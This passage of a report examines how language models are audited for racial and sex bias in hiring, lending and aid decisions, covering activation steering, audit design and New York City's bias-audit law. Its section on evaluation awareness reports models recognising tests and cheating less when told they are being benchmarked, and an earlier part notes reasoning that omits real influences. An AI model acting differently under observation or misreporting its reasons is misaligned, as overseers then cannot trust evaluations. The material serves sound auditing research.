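The true correlation may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased. A model can misread a question without relying on a stereotype, and such errors would weaken the measured correlation. The researchers also found that putting unbiased reasoning into the prompt generally made the models' answers fairer, and that biased reasoning had the opposite effect. Stated reasons can therefore influence a decision and still leave out other influences.

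Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably make its decisions fairer either. Tan and colleagues had 18 models explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before judging the Singaporean resumes. The average gap between the groups that fared best and worst rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in shortlisting. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern.

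The problem also occurs with subjects that aren't sensitive. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and write a plausible argument each time.

### Editing a model's representation of race

A language model represents each piece of text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called a state. Karvonen and Marks gave four open models invented scenarios involving either Black or White people. At each layer, they averaged the states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting *direction* describes how the numbers tend to change together when the person's race changes. They adjusted it so that the most variable numbers wouldn't dominate, and scaled it to a length of one.

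If h is the state and u is the direction, multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results gives h · u, which measures how far the state lies towards one group or the other. If b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this scale, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

Suppose texts about White people average 4 on this scale and texts about Black people average 10, so the midpoint is 7. The edit moves a state at 9 down to 7 and a state at 5 up to 7, without changing the rest of the state. The researchers made the same edit for sex and applied both edits at every layer to every piece of the text.

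They chose the midpoint because a simpler edit, which removed everything along the direction, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit nearly eliminated the gaps, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real resumes.

An auditor might train a program to guess an applicant's race from a model's internal states, but its success would show only that the states contain that information. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) explain in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* that such readings find correlations, whereas changing a state and observing the output tests for an effect. Karvonen and Marks kept the resumes, instructions and company details the same in their experiment. If editing the model's representations of race and sex removes the gap between groups, those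 representations, or something closely tied to them, helped to cause it. An explanation that mentions only skills and experience would then be incomplete.

However, they edited open models, while the explanations they searched came from commercial ones, so the edit is only indirect evidence about Claude's reasons. The name swap is direct evidence. Changing only the name and pronouns shifted Claude's decisions systematically, so reasons that never mention race or sex must leave something out. The edit helps explain how this can happen, because it suggests that the model reacts to the race and sex a name signals rather than to another feature of the name, such as its length. The college experiment supports this, because the edit reduced the gap there on resumes without names.

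The edit also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. In the realistic setting, that Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising one group's rate to the other's would have increased the overall rate by only about half the gap, or six points for a gap of 12. The edit must have changed something else, perhaps how strict the model was with everyone. Cook and Kazinnik's adjustment removed less of a gap, reducing differences in interest rates by only about a third.

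Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs of race and sex inside models that were writing out their reasoning. They found both about 70% of the way through the layers, which suggests that the models were processing information that didn't appear in their written reasoning. They treat this result as exploratory because they studied few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

### A racial signal behind equal mortgage decisions

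In those experiments, the decisions were already unequal, and the edit helped explain why. Tripathy and Buckmann instead examined a model whose decisions looked fair. Their 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Gemma-3 approved both racial groups at almost the same rate and was about equally confident in its decisions for each.

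For each pair, the researchers subtracted the model's state for the White-named application from its state for the Black-named one, just before the model answered. They averaged these differences across all pairs. The size of the average difference, which they call μ, rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

Much of this growth may reflect larger numbers throughout the model, because the difference was about 1% of the size of the whole state both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Still, the difference was more than ordinary variation between names, since pairs of names from the same racial group produced much smaller differences.

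To test whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the model's state, a technique called *steering*:

h′ = h + d × α × μ

Here d is +1 to push the state towards the Black-associated pattern and −1 to push it towards the White-associated one. The strength, α, went up to 40. Since μ is the average difference between the two versions of an application, a strength of 1 roughly matches the effect of changing the name.

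They ran the test on 100 of the pairs, in which Gemma-3 had approved 32 White-named and 31 Black-named applications.

| Name on the application | Original decision | Pushed towards | Effect of strong steering in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approved | Black pattern | Almost all became denials |
| Black-associated | Approved | White pattern | Little change |
| White-associated | Denied | Black pattern | Little change |
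| Black-associated | Denied | White pattern | Little change |

This asymmetry is evidence against the idea that any large disturbance makes the model deny loans. If that were true, pushing approved Black-named applications towards the White pattern should also have produced many denials.

Steering worked best in layers 18 to 24 and had little effect in later layers, even though the racial difference was largest in those later layers. The researchers took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At a strength of 10, it turned all 32 approvals into denials. They conclude that the late signal is still relevant to lending and that the model has learned not to use it in the later layers. It is also possible that the answer is mostly determined by then, so new information comes too late to change it. The lower strength doesn't necessarily mean a smaller intervention, because the difference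 from layer 46 is itself much larger.

As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the steering with differences between two White names or two Black names. These changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect depends on race, not just on swapping names. But the placebo differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same strength steered the model less strongly. A stricter placebo test would scale them up to match the size of the difference between White and Black names.

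Results from other models make the signal harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 also treated the two groups equally in its decisions, but steering worked best on approved applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma-3. The racial signal therefore doesn't have the same meaning in every model, such as higher risk for Black applicants. Llama-3.1 gave no reliable result because steering made it likely to produce something other than the two permitted answers. Tripathy and Buckmann don't treat this as evidence that Llama-3.1 is more robust.

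The researchers also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's state into separate features that people may be able to recognise, but found no feature that corresponded to race. An auditor who used only this tool might have concluded that Gemma-3 didn't represent race. The information may be spread across many features, or the tool may have been too coarse to isolate it.

### Does steering reveal discrimination or fragility?

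Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough to show that a model is safe to use in lending. They suggest that regulators could require developers to add demographic differences to a model's internal states and show that its decisions don't systematically change.

Critics could reply that a lender never adds 40 copies of a racial signal to an application. In normal use, the signal is present at its natural strength, and the name-swap test already measured its effect at that strength and found almost no gap. By this argument, the steering experiment shows only that someone could make the model discriminate.

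The size of the push also matters. At layer 24, 40 copies of a difference that is 1% of the state add up to about 40% of it, which may be well outside anything the model encounters in normal use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested steering on two simple language tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Making one model change verbs to the past tense took a push 77 times the size of the natural change, and making another translate into Spanish took a push 26 times the size. Pushes of the natural size barely worked, so steering can produce a particular answer without recreating the process that normally leads to it.

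Auditors can check whether an edit to a model's internal states changed its output only through general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes edits to a Gemma 3 model at two neighbouring positions in the text. The edits moved the model's states about equally far from their normal range but had very different effects on the confidence it reported, so general disruption was an unlikely explanation. A similar check for mortgages would compare pushing the model's states in the direction associated with race with pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. If the unrelated pushes also turned approvals into denials, the result would be weak evidence that race influenced the decisions.

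Neutralising a signal inside a model is better evidence of what the model normally does than amplifying it. Karvonen and Marks neutralised the signal by moving each internal state to a point between the two groups' averages, and an existing gap between the groups nearly vanished. Tripathy and Buckmann amplified a signal and created a gap where there had been none. Their result is still a reason for caution, because later changes to a model that has passed an audit can bring bias back.

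The required test would also need a limit on how strong a push a model must withstand. Almost any model that recognises the racial associations of names might fail if the push were strong enough. Without a limit, the requirement could penalise models for recognising those associations, even if they never treat applicants differently because of their names.

Both teams tested the same 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3. Its mortgage decisions were even across racial groups, but in hiring it favoured Black candidates once the prompt included details about the company. On a different set of loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found that it approved women 2.1 percentage points more often than men, usually without citing sex as a reason. Name-swap tests can detect such gaps if they cover the right conditions. The steering result would have been a poor guide to the racial gap in hiring,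 because pushing the model towards the Black-associated pattern produced denials, yet the model favoured Black candidates for jobs.

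## How much does the design of an audit determine its result?

Two audits of the same model can find opposite biases. In 2024, Nghiem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3 to choose among several job candidates and, separately, to set a salary for one candidate at a time. The models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing, but offered women lower salaries than equally qualified men. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares this audit with seven others. Two of the eight found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the reverse, and two, including this one, had mixed results.

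The eight audits also used different models, names and applications, so comparing them can't show how much the question mattered. Lukk isolated the question's effect by giving the same models the same cases in several formats.

### The same appeals in three formats

The cases were appeals for money to cover rent, medical bills or education, like those on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Lukk wrote them by hand and added names that signalled the claimant's sex and one of four racial groups. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals, and divided $10,000 among several. The table compares each minority group with White claimants.

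| Group | Rated one at a time | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a penalty. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but didn't fall behind. The differences are also small, since a penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The reason for someone's hardship mattered far more than their name. When dividing the money, models gave people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused it.

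Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In a *transparent* set, the appeals were identical except for the names. In a *disguised* set, each name came with a different appeal, so one set can't reveal the effect of a name. Lukk solved this by rotating the names, appeals and positions over four sets:

| Set | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, appeal 1 | Black, appeal 2 | Hispanic, appeal 3 | Asian, appeal 4 |
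| 2 | Black, appeal 3 | White, appeal 4 | Asian, appeal 1 | Hispanic, appeal 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, appeal 4 | Asian, appeal 3 | White, appeal 2 | Black, appeal 1 |
| 4 | Asian, appeal 2 | Hispanic, appeal 1 | Black, appeal 4 | White, appeal 3 |

Each group gets every appeal once and every position once, so a strong appeal or an early position helps all four groups equally. Any systematic difference between the groups' averages should therefore come from the names.

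The disguise greatly changed how models divided the money. The typical model gave every claimant an equal share in all the transparent sets that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap rose from $36 in transparent sets to $121 in disguised ones, where it was about 5% of an equal share ($2,500). The gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so random variation alone would produce an average above zero. Equal splitting removes this variation from the transparent sets but not from the disguised ones. Disguised sets with names from a single racial group and only the appeals varied would have shown how large a gap to expect by chance, but the benchmark has none.

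### Does the reversal appear in hiring and lending?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested Lukk's result in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used the same 40 names as Lukk, but their five models were mostly newer, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. The 36 planned comparisons covered the three fields, the three formats and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men. None of the comparisons was significant after correction.

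In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named ones when rated alone, about half the advantage Lukk found. In lending, they scored 0.045 points higher. Both results would have been significant if they had been the only tests. They point in the same direction as Lukk's ratings and most of the newer models in Gao, Jiang and Yan's resume audit, so a very small advantage may well be real. The hiring advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers let two of the models reason before rating the applications.

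The main test was whether Black candidates in hiring did better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but its margin of error ran from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this range includes a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported. Black candidates were also an odd group to choose, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test's failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence against Lukk's result.

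### When does finding no bias mean something?

To check that their analysis could detect a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four known sizes in their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the ranges for the two smallest include zero, so an auditor who didn't know about those disparities would have reported no bias. The penalty in dispute, 0.067, lies between those two disparities. The check tests only the analysis. The researchers planted the disparities in the rankings, not in the applications, so the check can't show whether the models detected what the names signalled.

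Stronger evidence comes from the *equivalence test* used to rule out a hiring gap of more than 0.067 positions. It combines two tests, one for each direction of the gap, each with a 5% risk of error. The auditor can run both at once by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checking that it lies entirely between −0.067 and 0.067 positions.

In hiring, the estimated difference between Black and White candidates was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027:

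0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the range are within 0.067 of zero. The audit couldn't exclude the penalty in lending or triage because their standard errors were larger, at 0.047 and 0.083. Even if the estimates had been exactly zero, the ranges would have extended 0.077 and 0.137 positions in each direction, beyond the margin.

The difference in precision comes from the amount of data. Vohra and Ravikiran began with 150 disguised groups of candidates in each field, then added 600 in hiring only. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching hiring's precision would take roughly three times as many groups in lending and nine times as many in triage.

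The hiring result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first estimate, although they disclosed this and fixed the margin before collecting it. More importantly, they report this tight bound for Black candidates, whereas the 0.067 penalty used to set the margin was for Asian claimants, so Asian job candidates may still face a ranking penalty.

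### Where a candidate appears in the list

The largest effect in the audit came from the order in which candidates were listed. Those listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher than they otherwise would have. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The difference between those two figures is uncertain, so the evidence shows only that position mattered about as much as any demographic trait the audit measured, and perhaps more.

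Rotating the order, as both studies did, stops this from distorting the comparison between groups. But an employer's system may not rotate the order. If it lists applicants alphabetically, for example, a preference for the first applicant could favour groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet, and an audit that rotates the order would miss this.

A mistake in distributing the names can also make an audit show a bias that doesn't exist. With Vohra and Ravikiran's original rating instructions for hiring, Black-named applicants averaged 3.20 points and White-named applicants 3.15. After they reworded the instructions slightly, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43, which made it look as though the new wording had made the models biased against Black applicants.

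The schedule for assigning names caused the gap by giving Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39, almost the same gap. When the researchers distributed the names evenly and repeated the test, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. An auditor should therefore check that the groups have equally strong applications in every part of the data, including any subset used for a side experiment.

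### Do models recognise the test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better during tests would make an audit misleading. To measure evaluation awareness, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new conversation with each model, showed it a request it had already answered, and asked what the request was for. In one version the model picked from five purposes, including a test of fairness, and in the other it answered in its own words.

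| How the four applications differed | Picked "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted | Ranked all four equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in names signalling race | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Only in a hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| In qualifications and names signalling race | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| In qualifications, with names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

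The multiple-choice question exaggerates recognition by listing the answer as an option. Models picked "fairness test" for 74% of the groups in the last row, although those groups contained no racial contrast. The unprompted answers are a better guide, and they suggest that the disguise worked, though they may miss cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it. Both questions came after the ranking, so neither shows whether the model recognised the test while making its decision.

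The last column of the table shows why a tie is hard to interpret. In the transparent test of race in the first row, every model ranked every group of candidates equal. An auditor who had run only that test could not tell whether the models were fair or had detected the test and suppressed a preference.

In the hobby test, models tied candidates who differed only in their hobbies as often as they tied candidates who differed in race, so the ties aren't a special response to race. But the models described the hobby groups as fairness tests 89% of the time, so they might have been careful there too. Identical applications and an obvious test always occurred together, so the audit can't separate their effects. The instructions also allowed equal ranks for equally deserving applications, which makes a tie the natural answer for both biased and unbiased models.

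Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to traits such as race and sex, because models split the money equally in only about 3% of the transparent sets that varied the cause of someone's need. But a model might treat the cause as a good reason to give one person more. The hobby test is the fairer comparison because a hobby provides no such reason, and in that test the models treated everyone equally. Lukk also accepts that equal splitting may be the correct response to identical appeals, or may have been learned from similar bias tests in the training data.

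### Test recognition in the newest models

Developers' own reports suggest that models are recognising tests more often. Anthropic examined internal readings from its models during automated tests of their general behaviour, and scored how far the models treated the situation as a test. The company linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

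In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on the model's evaluation awareness.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling them what it measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use,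 so the usual assumption that models behave better when tested can be wrong.

In a small outside experiment, peralice (2026) found a stronger effect in one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the added line, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI result because the added line included a hint about what the benchmark measured and the two experiments used different models.

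None of these experiments involved hiring or lending. If their results carry over, transparent name-swap tests are especially vulnerable, because four identical resumes under names from four racial groups show the model both that it is being tested and what the test measures. An auditor could check this by running the same disguised sets of resumes with and without a line saying the test is about racial bias. If the gap between racial groups changes, recognizing the test's purpose affects the result.

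### Where the two studies still conflict

The results of Lukk's audit and Vohra and Ravikiran's are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found only small demographic effects, and in both, Black names did slightly better when applications were rated one at a time. In both, comparing identical applications side by side also produced mostly ties when the format allowed them. Such ties give an auditor almost no information about how a model would treat applicants who differ.

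Lukk disagrees with Vohra and Ravikiran about whether ranking candidates side by side puts minorities at a disadvantage. This may be because Lukk required a strict order while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. A model that has to rank identical appeals must choose arbitrarily, and its choice may depend on the order in which they appear. But when Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's results, the penalty for Asian claimants was 0.075 positions in the disguised sets and 0.050 in the transparent ones. The appeals in the disguised sets differed from one another, and models almost never tried to tie them, so the ban on ties can't easily explain the whole penalty.

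The subject matter could also be responsible. Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's original appeals and found a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants, almost exactly the published figure. But the margin of error ran from a penalty of 0.173 to an advantage of 0.044, so this is only a hint that something about the appeals produces the effect. To settle the question, someone would have to give the same models both the aid appeals and the resumes, with and without ties, and collect enough rankings to detect a penalty of that size for each group.

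Even that experiment would leave out much of the context of a real decision. Both studies used instructions of a few sentences and turned off or limited the models' reasoning where possible. Auditors can therefore hide a test's purpose well and still miss gaps like those Karvonen and Marks found when they added company details to the prompt.

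## What does New York City's bias-audit law measure?

Employers in New York City must have their screening software audited for bias every year, normally using records of real applicants. No law required the audits described so far, and most of them used invented or altered applications. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

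The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an *automated employment decision tool* to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law defines such a tool as software that uses AI, machine learning or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Enforcement began in July 2023.

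The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted "substantially assists" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same model on the same kind of applicant, and only one would need an audit. An employer could also describe the model's score as just one factor among several, even if its recruiters nearly always follow it, as participants did in the University of Washington experiment.

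A language model that scores, ranks or recommends applicants produces the kind of output the law covers. One that only summarises resumes may not, because the rules require a prediction or a classification. According to the department's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't apply when an employer searches a resume bank for people to invite to apply, because it covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion.

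The employer is responsible for having the audit done, although the vendor may arrange it. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio.

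Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, but adds that the law doesn't make clear whether violations multiply with the number of tools, applicants or job postings.

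### How the auditor calculates the ratios

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The department's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants, and part of that example appears below.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
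| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Comparing groups by race and sex together can reveal opposite biases that cancel out when race and sex are examined separately. For example, one early audit found a penalty for Black men and a preference for Black women.

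An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means fewer than 52 people. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is the one for Native American women, and the auditor could omit it. The exemption makes statistical sense because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio. In the published audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

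If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who scored above the median. The impact ratio is then a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women scored above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

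Comparing only scoring rates doesn't account for how far above the median people scored, which can hide a large gap among the top candidates. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. But if 20 of the White applicants and five of the Black applicants score above 90, and the employer interviews only those 25 people, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

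About half of all applicants score above the median, so the measure is also as insensitive as it would be for a lenient screener. For two groups of similar size, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if their rates differ by ten percentage points or more, whereas a gap of under two points was enough for the selective screener discussed earlier. Tied scores cause another problem. If 60 of 100 applicants tie at the median score of 80, the audit counts them the same as the lowest scorers.

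Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no specific action in response to the results. In the department's scoring example, 14 of the 23 ratios are below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.33. The law would let an employer publish those figures and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an applicant or a regulator might use a low ratio as evidence.

### What an audit of real decisions can detect

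All these calculations use task outputs. The auditor doesn't have to examine the model's stated principles, the reasons it gives or its internal representations. The notice to candidates must list what the tool assesses, but the employer writes that list, and it doesn't explain any particular decision. A statement from the model that it will ignore race wouldn't change the audit results, and neither would a strong racial signal in its internal states unless that signal affected its decisions.

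The law's data requirement is a strength. An audit must use records of the tool's use on actual candidates ("historical data") if there are enough of them. The model produced those results during ordinary screening, with whatever prompt and company details the employer had supplied. Artificial tests, by contrast, can omit details that change a model's behaviour and can be detected by the model as tests.

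Historical data, like any selection rates from real applicants, can't show why a group did worse. A name-swap test could isolate the effect of names, but an employer with enough historical data can't substitute one for the required audit. The employer could ask the auditor to run both, because the rules set only a minimum.

When historical data are too scarce, the auditor may use test data. The department's only standard for these data is that the summary must explain their source, so an auditor could presumably use name-swapped resumes. The resulting ratio would look like one from real applicants, but it would measure whether names change decisions rather than whether the groups advance at similar rates.

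The auditor also can't guess an applicant's race or sex from a name or address, as Coots and colleagues did in their study of personal loans. Applicants who don't state their race or sex go into an "unknown" category, and the summary reports only how many there are. This rule prevents misclassification, but if many people decline to answer, the ratios may describe an unrepresentative fraction of applicants.

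An audit is valid for a year, but the vendor of a product based on a language model might switch to a newer model or reword its prompt several times in that period. The rules don't specify whether such a change creates a new tool that needs a new audit. Karvonen and Marks found that adding company details to a prompt could produce a gap of several points, so an audit's ratios may be a poor guide to decisions made months later.

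### How many employers comply?

For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its use falls outside the narrow definition, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. An outsider can't tell these cases from a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York City.

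The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

The published audits are a poor guide to how fair hiring software is in general, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A low impact ratio could help an applicant sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the fine for not publishing. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

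The city has done little to find missing or faulty audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" in a report. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

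Those 17 concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, including the Cornell researchers' list. The Comptroller's figure therefore describes companies that had at least tried to comply, and it can't be used to estimate how many others should have published an audit but didn't.

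The department has relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one, since they may not know that software screened them. The complaint system worked badly even for those who did know. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about these tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

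The sources disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* reports that it does not, while the Comptroller concluded that it does and that the department rarely opens such investigations. In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

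Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert is about the department's work in general, which covers many consumer and labour laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

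### What pooled results can hide

The measurement itself has a problem that better enforcement wouldn't fix. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different types of positions. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Suppose a tool screens applicants for two positions, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

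| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Position B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position has a ratio well below 0.8, to the disadvantage of Black applicants in A and White applicants in B. These disparities cancel out when the positions are pooled, giving a ratio of 1.0, but a Black applicant who applied only for position A still faced the disparity there.

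Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in real data. They analysed about 4.2 million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, whose tools are not language models. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of other people in its database. It then recommends applicants who resemble the employees. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

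Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had already reached a similar conclusion from pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the number of positions tested.

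| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the affected positions drew more applicants. This may partly reflect the method, since a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply. Grouping the positions by occupation wasn't enough to reveal the problem, because all the ratios were above 0.8 except those for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

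The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. These results don't establish that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer as well. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Many were also outside the United States, so the study applies an American standard to hiring in other countries.

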